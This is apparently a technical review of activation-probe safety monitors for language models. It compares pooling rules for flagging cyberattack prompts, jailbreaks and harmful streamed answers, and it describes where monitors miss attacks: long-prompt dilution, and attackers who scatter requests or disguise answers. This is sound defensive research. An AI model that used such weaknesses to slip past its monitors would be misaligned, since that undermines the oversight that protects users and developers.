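|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, long ordinary | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.23 |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 6.71 |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 11.48 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 8.58 |
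| Missed long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 3.03 |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 26.25 |
| Missed jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Missed rewritten attacks | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 42.46 |
| **Total error** | **6.18** | **8.63** | **3.53** | **2.64** |
| Total without long prompts | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The two linear probes come from the same training procedure and differ only in how they pool at test time, although the choice among seeds may have picked different training runs for the two. The EMA rule, which takes the maximum over short running averages, finds nearly all the long attacks that the mean misses. Its total error is still higher, because missing fewer long attacks lowers the total by only 1.7 points, while extra false alarms on long ordinary prompts raise it by 5.7 points.

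Part of the problem is that the threshold comes from short prompts and is too low for a maximum over long ones. When Kramár and colleagues weight misses at 1 instead of 5, which raises the threshold, the EMA probe flags 4.19% of long ordinary prompts and misses 4.76% of long attacks. Its linear scores therefore separate most long attacks from long ordinary prompts, though the false positive rate is still too high for practical use.

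Without the long prompts, the EMA probe misses 2.95% of jailbreaks, compared with 70.48% for the mean probe, and the two have nearly the same false positive rate on short ordinary prompts. As with the bioweapons prompts, the mean probe's failure on jailbreaks fits the dilution explanation.

The attention probe misses 2.40% of jailbreaks, but at a lower false positive rate of 0.3%. At its stricter threshold, the EMA probe has a similar false positive rate, 0.35%, and misses 6.76%. A better pooling rule on linear scores therefore achieves over 90% of the attention probe's improvement on jailbreaks, which comes from an MLP and learned pooling together. On rewritten attacks, the EMA probe does better than the attention probe at this threshold, missing 26.91% compared with 43.39%.

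Even at the stricter threshold, the linear EMA probe flags 67.21% of the hard negatives, which are harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It seems to react to passages that merely sound like an attack. The attention probe flags only 3.28% of these conversations, but either its MLP or its learned token weights could be the reason.

### Attention fails on long prompts, but not because it flags too many

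The attention probe and the windowed attention probe use the same MLP but pool differently. Windowed pooling cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.88% to 3.03% and total error from 3.53% to 2.64%. On short attacks, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, the two probes differ by less than 1.5 percentage points. The entire reduction in total error comes from long prompts, and without them the attention probe would have slightly lower total error.

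Kramár and colleagues write that they developed MultiMax because attention triggers too many false alarms on long texts. In their results, however, the attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed almost nine in ten long attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

The high miss rate may come from the threshold rather than from attention losing the signal. If dilution lowers the scores of all long prompts, long attacks might still score higher than ordinary long prompts, and a lower threshold for long prompts could catch many of them. An AUROC on long prompts alone would show how much of the failure comes from the threshold, but the published results give only error rates at chosen thresholds.

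The size of the windowed probe's lead also depends on the weighting. With misses weighted at 1 instead of 5, the totals are 0.88% for the windowed probe and 0.94% for the attention probe. The lead under the main weighting is unlikely to be due to a lucky seed. When Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training runs and chose the best by validation error, the windowed probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. This calculation does not account for chance in the choice of test prompts.

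Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, had a total error of 2.04%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%. One version of Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe had a higher total error, 2.50%, although they state that it outperforms all the language models. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

### The same maximum after different training

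Several probes use MultiMax at test time but another rule in training, which shows how strongly the training rule affects the result:

| Rule in training | Rule at test time | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long ordinary | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
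| Windows | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Windows | Windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

With MultiMax at test time, total error ranges from 2.50% to 21.93% depending only on the training rule. Attention training probably does worst because a token's value hardly affects the score when its query logit is low, so training does little to correct a value that is too high. MultiMax doesn't use the query, so it selects exactly those tokens.

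Training with MultiMax itself corrects this, but each head learns from only one token per text at a time. Windowed training lets up to 10 tokens per head contribute and still penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless text. That may be why it produces the best weights even for a plain maximum.

In the Gemini experiment, using the maximum as the verdict rule worked well after windowed training and badly after attention training. The high-stakes experiment, where a probe trained with the maximum did worse than the mean, is therefore weak evidence about the maximum as a verdict rule.

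Doubling the heads from 10 to 20 raises the MultiMax-trained probe's false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%. The noise example from the first section suggests a reason. Lengthening a text from 1,000 to 900,000 tokens raises the expected maximum of pure noise by about 1.6 standard deviations. MultiMax adds up the heads, so the expected total rises by about 16 of these standard deviations with 10 heads and 32 with 20. If the heads' errors are independent, doubling the heads increases the total's variation between short texts only about 1.4 times, so long ordinary texts are more likely to exceed a threshold set on short ones.

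The windowed probe tolerates the extra heads much better. With 20 heads, its total error is 2.74% when tested using windows and 4.50% when tested using MultiMax.

### Long training prompts and lucky seeds

The attention probe can handle long texts if it is trained on them. When Kramár and colleagues trained one on both short and long prompts, its total error fell from 3.53% to 2.38%, slightly below the windowed probe's. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long ordinary prompts. Unlike the other probes' miss rates, 1.34% is not a multiple of 1/231, so this probe's set of long attacks may have been different. The pooling rule and the MLP stayed the same, so the gain comes from the training data and the training procedure adapted to them.

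Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe gets most of the benefit from short training prompts alone. Windows are therefore a cheaper substitute for long training data, and the attention probe's failure is not inherent to softmax pooling at these lengths.

The results for individual seeds point the same way. These are the total errors of the median seed, the seed with the lowest validation error and the best seed on the test data, as Kramár and colleagues report them:

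| Probe | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best possible seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Windowed attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| MultiMax in training and at test time | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

The best attention probe had a lower error than the best windowed one. If it had missed 88% of long attacks, those misses alone would have added 1.5 points to its total error, leaving only 0.3 points for all other errors, compared with 2.0 for the chosen seed. It therefore must have caught most long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

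A likely reason is that its query learned a larger gap between the logits of relevant and ordinary tokens. At 900,000 tokens, the gap has to be about 4.5 larger than at 10,000 to have the same effect. Training on short prompts doesn't require such a gap, but some starting points may produce it by chance. Those runs can't be identified with a validation set that has no long prompts. Adding a few hundred long prompts to the validation set might make this possible, and would take much less compute than training on long prompts.

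### An automated search also finds the maximum

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

An early design, MultiMax with a trained weight for each head, had a total error of 2.87%. The final design takes the maximum and minimum of each feature over the text. It also multiplies each feature by a trained gate, which can shrink the feature at some tokens and enlarge it at others. Its total error was 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the windowed probe's.

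The search rediscovered maximum-type pooling, which was not in the starting program. But the score that guided it counted errors on long prompts, although the probes were trained on short ones. The result therefore shows that a maximum works well when long prompts are included in the score, not that a search on short prompts would have found the same rule. Some of the progress during the search was also luck, since the system could raise its score by finding designs that happened to have favourable seeds.

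### The missing mean-pooled MLP

The attention probe has a total error of 3.53%, compared with 6.18% for the linear mean probe, but it adds both an MLP and learned pooling. Testing a mean-pooled MLP would help separate their effects. Kramár and colleagues define such a probe and write that MultiMax generalizes better to long prompts, but their results tables include no value for the mean-pooled MLP.

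Even that value would leave some doubt, because an MLP applied at each token can itself act as pooling. One check is to apply the same MLP after averaging instead. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compared the two placements for detecting false statements by language models, and AUROC differed by at most 0.002. So with mean pooling, the MLP gained almost nothing from access to individual tokens.

With the maximum, the same change raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057. The coordinate-wise maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings on raw activations, but better in all twelve after the MLP. This suggests that the MLP and the maximum work better together than either does alone. If the same is true of cyber prompts, there may be no single correct way to divide the gain between them. However, detecting false statements is a different task, and its texts are much shorter than a million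 tokens.

### A linear baseline that was hard to train

To see whether their findings hold elsewhere, Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, using the open model Gemma-2-9B. They again trained 100 seeds and report the median AUROC for each dataset. The table shows six of the nine datasets for which they give separate figures:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Their own linear probe | Attention with MLP |
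|---|---|---|---|
| Technology news | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Entertainment news | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truthful answers | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| **Median of all nine** | **0.951** | **0.815** | **0.983** |

The logistic regression and the linear probe both compute a weighted sum, so the gap of 0.137 between their medians cannot come from nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training setup, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. They therefore use the logistic regression results from the earlier study as their linear baseline.

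The logistic regression baseline, however, reads only the last token, while the linear probe of the Gemini experiments takes the mean over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose the strength of the baseline's weight penalty by cross-validation. The linear probe did slightly better than logistic regression on the two news datasets, where almost every word may hint at the topic. It did much worse on virtue ethics and justice, where the answer depends on how the parts of a text fit together and the last token may hold the model's summary. Poor training alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so taking the mean may also have contributed to the linear probe's poor results.

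The gap between 0.951 and 0.983 is also hard to interpret, because the attention probe differs from the logistic regression in readout, pooling and training. Among the probes with an MLP and 10 heads, the choice of pooling made little difference. MultiMax and windowed attention both had a median of 0.979, compared with 0.983 for attention. The texts in this collection have at most 1,024 tokens, so a pooling rule that resists dilution is less useful here than it would be on million-token prompts.

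The best evidence here for the nonlinear readout comes from the commonsense morality dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues' attention probe, which had no MLP, scored 0.86, only a little above logistic regression at 0.83. The new attention probe scored 0.94, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP may explain the difference. Both probes pool with attention, so learned pooling alone cannot explain the gain. But the new probe also has 10 heads instead of one and was trained differently, and the result comes from a single dataset. A 10-head attention probe without the MLP would be a fairer comparison.

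### Did the same problem affect the Gemini results?

The same training setup may have hurt the linear probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues list one set of training settings, with 1,000 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001. With these settings, no weight can move much more than 0.1 from its starting value.

The variation between seeds suggests that training stopped too early. A linear mean probe has a convex loss, so training should lead to nearly the same weights from any starting point. The 100 mean probes had similar errors, but with the EMA rule, the error was 8.4% for the median seed and 4.7% for the best. If the seed affects only the starting weights, some of the initial randomness must have remained after training. This randomness would largely cancel out in an average over the text, but it could strongly affect a single token's score, and therefore the maximum.

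Weight decay should remove such leftovers, but with standard AdamW these settings shrink a weight by only about 0.03% over the whole run. Cunningham and colleagues' EMA probe used a strong weight penalty and applied a sigmoid to each token's score, a step missing from the formula in the Gemini study. A more carefully trained EMA probe could therefore have done better than 8.63%, perhaps much better.

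A better-trained mean probe might also have narrowed the gap between 6.18% and 3.53%. It would probably still have missed most long attacks, since dilution affects any mean, whatever its weights. The comparison between attention and windowed pooling is more reliable because it does not depend on the linear baseline.

### Later reruns on open models

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested MultiMax with 10 heads and an MLP of width 100 on four open models. In their first experiment, they took a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens and inserted text with personal data into half of them. On Qwen3.5-9B, an MLP applied to the average activation detected the insertions with 72% accuracy, while MultiMax reached 100% on the 100 test documents.

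Both probes contain an MLP, and the weaker one has 20 times as many parameters, so neither nonlinearity as such nor size can explain MultiMax's gain. The most likely cause is that MultiMax can work on individual tokens. But it used a middle layer while the other probe used the last layer, so the choice of layer could also have helped.

In a second task, the probes had to detect whether a user's message contradicts the developer's instructions. The baseline here was an MLP on the last token alone, again at the last layer:

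| Model | MLP, last token | MultiMax | Probe on the extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.7% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.7% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% |

The right-hand column shows Zhang and colleagues' proposed method. Some models have an extra layer that drafts upcoming tokens to speed up text generation. The method adds one trained vector to the end of the text, runs that vector through this layer and reads the result with a linear probe. The layer's attention collects information from the whole text, much as the suffix did in the bioweapons experiment. The method also matched MultiMax's 100% on personal data. A probe can thus do well with a single vector and a linear readout if the model has already pooled the text, although the extra layer also has nonlinear parts.

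A third study combined suffixes with the pooling rules themselves. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the input after each user message. They trained probes on data from 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmless chat, each time leaving out one collection for testing. The table shows the average gain in AUROC points, on a scale of 0 to 100, over five versions of the instruction:

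| Probe | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| MultiMax | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| MLP | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

These gains measure how much the instruction helped each probe, so they can't be used to rank the probes. MultiMax may have gained most on Gemma because it started from a lower score. David and Fomin found that, for probes that read a single position, the instruction helped most where the original probe was weakest.

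The gains show that pooling over the original text had not captured everything the instruction could add. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the instruction seems to change how the model represents the input, not just tell it which kind of evidence to collect. This limits what any pooling rule can achieve on its own, because pooling can only combine what the activations already contain.

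## Harm in streamed answers: linear probes trained with pooling in the loss

The Gemini probes screen prompts, but a prompt that looks innocent can still lead to a harmful answer, so some safeguards also check the answer while the model writes it. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were fine-tuned language models that checked prompts and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Attackers later exploited the separation by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

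In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that reads the answer together with its prompt. It halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses per attempt, but took 50% more compute to run. A linear probe can use the same context with almost no extra compute, because every activation in the answer already depends on the prompt, so the team also trained one. In April 2026, Xuanli He, Bilgehan Sel and colleagues, including Cunningham and Wei, changed how this probe is trained in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*.

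The probes in both studies score each token with a weighted sum and differ in how the token scores enter the training loss. A nonlinear readout therefore cannot explain any difference in their performance.

### Why a harmless opening drifts towards 0.5

A streaming safeguard stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold, so the probe must produce a usable score at every token. But the training label covers the whole exchange. The simplest training method is to compare the probe's output at every token with that label. If the probe gives a probability p of harm, the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln p when the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless.

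Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Up to the point where they part, their activations are identical, so the probe must give both the same p. Their combined loss at each token of the opening is

−ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. More generally, if a share π of the exchanges with this opening turn harmful, the best value is p = π. That is a sensible forecast of how the exchange will end, but it is a poor verdict on what the model has written so far. The weights that raise the score of harmless openings are also the ones that have to detect harmful passages, so the two aims compete.

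### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to this training. They first average the scores of the 16 latest tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Here zₜ is the linear score at token t. If one token scores +12 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3, so a single alarming word rarely triggers a flag. If nine tokens score +4 and the other seven score −4, the average is +0.5.

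Then they weight the loss at each position by a softmax over the smoothed scores:

L = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

In this formula, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is the label of the exchange, σ is the sigmoid and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. The positions where the probe is most confident of harm therefore dominate the loss. Three invented exchanges with 100 positions each show the effect:

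| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns harmful late | 80 at −4, then 20 at +4 | 3.22 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 100 at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 99 at −4, one at +4 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

The first two rows show ideal behaviour for a streaming monitor, but the plain average penalizes the first row heavily for its harmless opening. The softmax gives those 80 positions only 0.13% of the weight in total. In the third row, one high score would stop a harmless answer. This mistake barely raises the plain average, but it makes the weighted loss almost as high as if the whole exchange had scored +4.

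The weighted loss behaves much like a loss on the highest score, but it is easier to train with. A softmax spreads the training signal over more positions than a maximum does, as *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) explains for audio clips. Early in training, when all scores are similar, the softmax weights all positions about equally. Its weights concentrate only once some positions score well above the rest.

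McKenzie and colleagues' softmax-weighted probe averages the scores first and then computes a single loss against the label. The new loss is an average of the losses computed at every position. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, the average of the losses cannot be lower than the loss of the average score. But the gap may be small. In the false-alarm example, averaging the scores first would give a loss of 3.77 instead of 3.89. At equal temperatures, the two methods can therefore affect training similarly, and the smoothing may be the larger change.

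Cunningham, Wei and colleagues base the verdict on an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token mean, which reduces the stored numbers from 16 to one. The safeguard acts if this average ever crosses the threshold, so the verdict on an exchange depends on the highest running average, as in the earlier bioweapons experiment. They didn't try the moving average in training, because the sliding window already worked well.

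*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a detector on the average activations of whole texts, without streaming training, then scores longer and longer beginnings of each answer. Averaging makes such a detector slow to react. If a linear detector scored each of 1,000 harmless tokens −4 and each token of a harmful passage after them +4, the average would rise above zero only after more than 1,000 harmful tokens, while an average over the last 16 tokens would do so after nine.

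### Removing one change at a time

The test data are about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The team set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it.

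With both smoothing and weighting, the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It let through more with only one of them, and the most with neither. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), the bar chart shows that removing either one roughly triples the rate, which would put it near 4%.

All four probes are linear, and according to the paper, the evaluation uses the same moving average to reach a verdict for each. The improvement therefore seems to come from how pooling in the loss changed the learned weights. The Gemini experiment also suggests this, since windowed training there produced the best weights even when a plain maximum was used to pool the scores.

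Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tried a loss built on the highest smoothed probability so far. This matches how a streaming safeguard works, because one flag blocks everything after it. But this loss did worse than the softmax-weighted loss. So did a version that moved gradually from the current probability to the maximum during training. They point out that the maximum passes the training signal through a single position.

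The shared-opening problem may also have contributed, because taking the maximum only reduces it. Suppose two exchanges of equal length share a harmless opening that takes up half of each, and the harmful one later gets a probability near 1. If the loss applies at every position, a high probability in the opening raises the loss more with the maximum than without it, because the harmless exchange keeps that probability to the end. The best probability for the opening falls from 1/2 to 1/3, still far from 0.

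The size of the window mattered too. Performance was best at around 16 tokens and worse at both extremes.

### Probes and fine-tuned classifiers

The best probe let through fewer attacks than a fine-tuned classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost matched one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

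Setting the threshold on WildChat makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because few WildChat conversations resemble a request for dangerous science. The probe raised more false alarms than the classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the classifiers also tend to make different mistakes. Rankings of attack attempts were less similar between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between two classifiers, and averaging the scores from the probe and that classifier caught more attacks than either score alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The decision on that traffic is based on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about an eighth of the compute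 of a similar system whose first stage was a small classifier instead of a probe.

Attackers found one serious weakness in this system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older system, which had no probe. This is too little evidence to call the new system more robust, because at the older system's rate, attackers would find one serious weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

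### Reading every layer

The 1.4% figure comes from a probe that joins the activations of all layers into one long vector. More attacks got through when the probe used only every second or every fourth layer. The gain from using all layers doesn't come from pooling, because each token still gets one score and the same rule combines the scores. The readout is also still a weighted sum, but of more numbers.

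A linear probe that reads more layers can gain some of what a nonlinear readout would provide. Each layer computes its activations nonlinearly from the previous layer's, so a weighted sum over layers 20 and 30 is generally not a weighted sum of layer 20 alone. For example, a linear probe on layer 20 can't detect an exclusive-or of two features there, but if the model has computed it by layer 30, a linear probe can read the result from that layer. Part of the advantage an MLP has over a linear probe on a single layer, such as the one the Gemini probes used, might therefore disappear if the linear probe reads every layer.

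*Constitutional Classifiers++* does not compare the all-layer probe with a probe on one well-chosen layer, and results elsewhere are mixed on how much the extra layers add. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers performed about as well as those on a single layer at 80% of the model's depth. Small MLP probes did better on that single layer than on all layers for both safety datasets. These results are AUROCs, which can hide differences at thresholds as strict as a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

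*ForeSight* (2026) reports a much larger gap on Llama-3.1-8B, with an average F1 of 73.1 for its multi-layer method and 59.9 for what it calls the best single-layer probe. But the multi-layer method also selects a small set of features. On Mistral-7B, selecting features instead of using the full activations raised F1 from 80.0 to 86.7, so the extra layers may account for only part of the gap on Llama.

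### When technical words trigger the alarm

Harmless conversations among biologists share many words with requests for help with weapons. He et al. argue that softmax and maximum pooling make false alarms on such conversations likely, because both let the result depend on a few high-scoring tokens. In one of their examples, the sliding-window probe flagged a harmless request from a novelist who wanted a believable name for an invented disease and mentioned "Neo-Ebola".

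*The Illusion of Intent* offers more drastic evidence that probes rely on individual words. Removing the most predictive words from prompts lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. If the probes had only lost their signal, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.5. Below 0.10, they ranked the harmful prompt under the harmless one in over 90% of pairs, so removing the words probably changed the two groups of text in different ways.

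He et al. keep the 16-token windows but replace the softmax-weighted loss with top-K pooling. During training, the score of an exchange is the average of its K highest window scores, with K = 8, and the loss compares this score with the label. *Top-K Pooling with Patch Contrastive Learning for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) had used the same rule on images for the same reason, to keep one misclassified patch from determining the label of a whole image.

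A simplified example with six separate windows and K = 2 shows the idea:

| Exchange | Window scores | Maximum | Average of the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, one technical phrase | 3, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | 2, 2, 1, −3, −3, −3 | 2 | 2 |

The maximum ranks the harmless exchange higher, while the top-2 average ranks the two correctly.

A second term in the loss penalizes uneven scores within harmless exchanges:

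V = Σₜ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ, with pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2)

The weight pₜ is larger for higher scores, and μ is the average score under these weights. For the harmless exchange in the table, V is 9.0. He and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, so it adds 0.09 to a loss of 0.69. If training lowers the technical phrase's score to −3 like the rest, the penalty falls to zero. They leave harmful exchanges out of this term because evidence of harm can appear in several separate places, and including them usually made the results worse.

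### Eight windows can share one phrase

The real windows overlap, which weakens the argument for top-K pooling. A new window begins at every token, so each token away from the ends of a text belongs to 16 windows. Suppose a harmless text contains a five-token technical phrase, with each token in the phrase scoring +4 and every other token scoring −1. Twelve windows contain the whole phrase, and each averages 0.56, so the average of the top eight windows equals the maximum. The two rules give the same score for any single run of up to nine such tokens.

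Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so top-K pooling doesn't require evidence from different parts of a text. *Bayesian Nonparametric Submodular Video Partition for Robust Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes the same weakness in video, where the top segments may all come from one stretch.

Top-K pooling could also improve the probe because the weight on the highest-scoring windows doesn't shrink as the training text gets longer. Suppose a harmless exchange has 20 windows that score 0 because of a technical phrase, while the rest score −4. The softmax gives those 20 about 80% of the weight if there are 300 windows, but only 27% if there are 3,000, so the loss does less to correct the false alarm in the longer text. Top-K pooling puts all the weight on the highest windows at either length. If so, the softmax concentrates too little on the suspicious words in long harmless texts,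 whereas He and colleagues think it concentrates too much.

The tests of different settings don't show which of the two accounts is right. Performance rose when K went from 4 to 8 and fell at 16, which suggests that some averaging helps. Lowering the softmax temperature would be a more direct test, because it would restore the weight on suspicious windows without requiring support from several of them.

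### Results by model and domain

He et al. compared six probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using activations from all layers. The biology test has two parts. One combines about 7,000 exchanges from attackers with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations, and the other, Bio-Conv, contains harmful and harmless conversations about biology. The chemistry test compares requests about chemical weapons with seven collections of harmless text, including exam questions. The high-stakes test uses the six datasets from McKenzie et al.

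The table shows log-space AUROC as a percentage of the largest possible area. The chemistry and high-stakes figures are averages over the published results for each dataset. For the first three probes, He and colleagues give the biology averages only in a chart.

| Domain and model | Mean | Softmax | Attention | Windowed attention, MLP | Sliding window | Top-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
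| Biology, Llama | – | – | – | 56.5 | 65.4 | **82.2** |
| Biology, Qwen | – | – | – | 55.2 | 60.9 | **80.5** |
| Biology, Gemma | – | – | – | 73.2 | 70.5 | **84.6** |
| Chemistry, Llama | 55.7 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 70.1 | 78.9 | **81.7** |
| Chemistry, Qwen | 48.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 | **76.2** |
| Chemistry, Gemma | 54.6 | 62.7 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 76.4 | **78.1** |
| High-stakes, Llama | 67.1 | 67.7 | **69.7** | 62.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
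| High-stakes, Qwen | 68.3 | 68.4 | **69.6** | 60.1 | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| High-stakes, Gemma | 70.8 | 69.2 | **72.3** | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.9 |

The published chemistry results for Gemma swap the labels of the two attention probes. The row labeled windowed attention averages 73.8, but a separate table gives 72.4 for that probe, which matches the row below it. The table here corrects the swap.

Most of the gain on biology comes from top-K pooling. Without the variance penalty, it scored higher than the sliding-window probe by 13.5 points on Llama, 16.9 on Qwen and 12.3 on Gemma. The penalty added another 1.8 to 3.3 points.

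The gain is also much larger on Bio-Conv. On Qwen, top-K with the penalty led the sliding-window probe by 7 points on the mix of attacks and ordinary conversations and by about 32 on Bio-Conv. On Gemma, the leads were 1 and 27 points. This supports He and colleagues' view that pooling matters most when harmless texts share the vocabulary of harmful ones. It also means the result depends heavily on one in-house dataset.

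On chemistry, the lead over the sliding-window probe is only 1.7 to 2.8 points. On Llama, the top-K result varied between training runs by about as much as the lead. Two larger Qwen models showed similar leads of 3.6 and 3.5 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

He and colleagues also built a keyword test by having a language model place 64 alarming biological terms in clearly innocent settings, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on the resulting 448 prompts than on the main biology test. The top-K probe beat the sliding-window probe by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but ranked second on both models. Most probes also wrongly flagged questions about a game in which the player spreads a virus as harmful.

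On chemistry, the choice of activations mattered more than the choice between these two pooling rules. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The top-K probe scored 12.0 points higher on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma when it instead read the separate outputs of the model's MLP blocks. These blocks are part of the language model, so the probe's readout stayed linear.

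### Is the 35.55% gain relative?

He and colleagues say their method improves detection at a false positive rate of 1% "by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines". The figure is probably in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative gain, such as from 50% to 68%.

The 16.80% increase in log-space AUROC reported alongside the 35.55 figure is a difference in points. On the biology test with Llama, the score rose from 65.35 to 82.15, a relative gain of 25.7%. The 35.55 is probably also a difference in points, from the same comparison, although the two detection rates behind it appear only in a chart. If so, the sliding-window probe caught at most 64.45% of harmful exchanges, since the top-K probe can't catch more than 100%.

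The third figure in the same passage, that the method "reduces the remaining error margin by 31.2%", is relative. The AUROC rose from 97.40 to 98.21, which removes 0.81 of the 2.60 points that separated it from a perfect score. The same improvement is less than one point of AUROC but almost 17 points of log-space AUROC, and the large gain applies only at low false positive rates.

### A nonlinear readout that lost to linear ones

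The windowed attention probe, which keeps the MLP from the Gemini study, is the only one of the six with a nonlinear readout. It scored below the linear sliding-window probe in seven of the nine rows, below the linear top-K probe in eight, and below linear attention in five of the six rows that include both.

So an MLP at each token was not enough to beat better-trained linear scores. If detecting harm in these texts mostly required a nonlinear readout, the only probe with one should have done better. The comparison doesn't show that the MLP was useless, though, because the pooling also differed. Adding two probes would help separate the effects: one with windowed attention and a linear readout, and one with top-K pooling and an MLP.

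The windowed attention probe may also have been at a disadvantage in training. In the Gemini study it had 10 heads and read one layer, but the formula here has one head and takes in every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, that gives the MLP about 13 million weights, compared with 262,000 in the top-K probe. He and colleagues trained all the probes with the same learning rate. Windowed attention's score of 46 on the Mental Health dataset with Qwen looks like a failed run, since every other probe scored at least 72.

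He and colleagues may also have tuned their own method more thoroughly than its competitors. They report how K, the penalty and the moving average affect results on the biology and chemistry test sets, but took the sliding-window probe's window and temperature from the earlier study. If they chose their settings from those results, the top-K scores are somewhat too high. The moving average is less of a concern because both probes did best with the same setting, which gave each new token a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The earlier bioweapons study had settled on 0.5.

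### Three thousand tokens and three hundred

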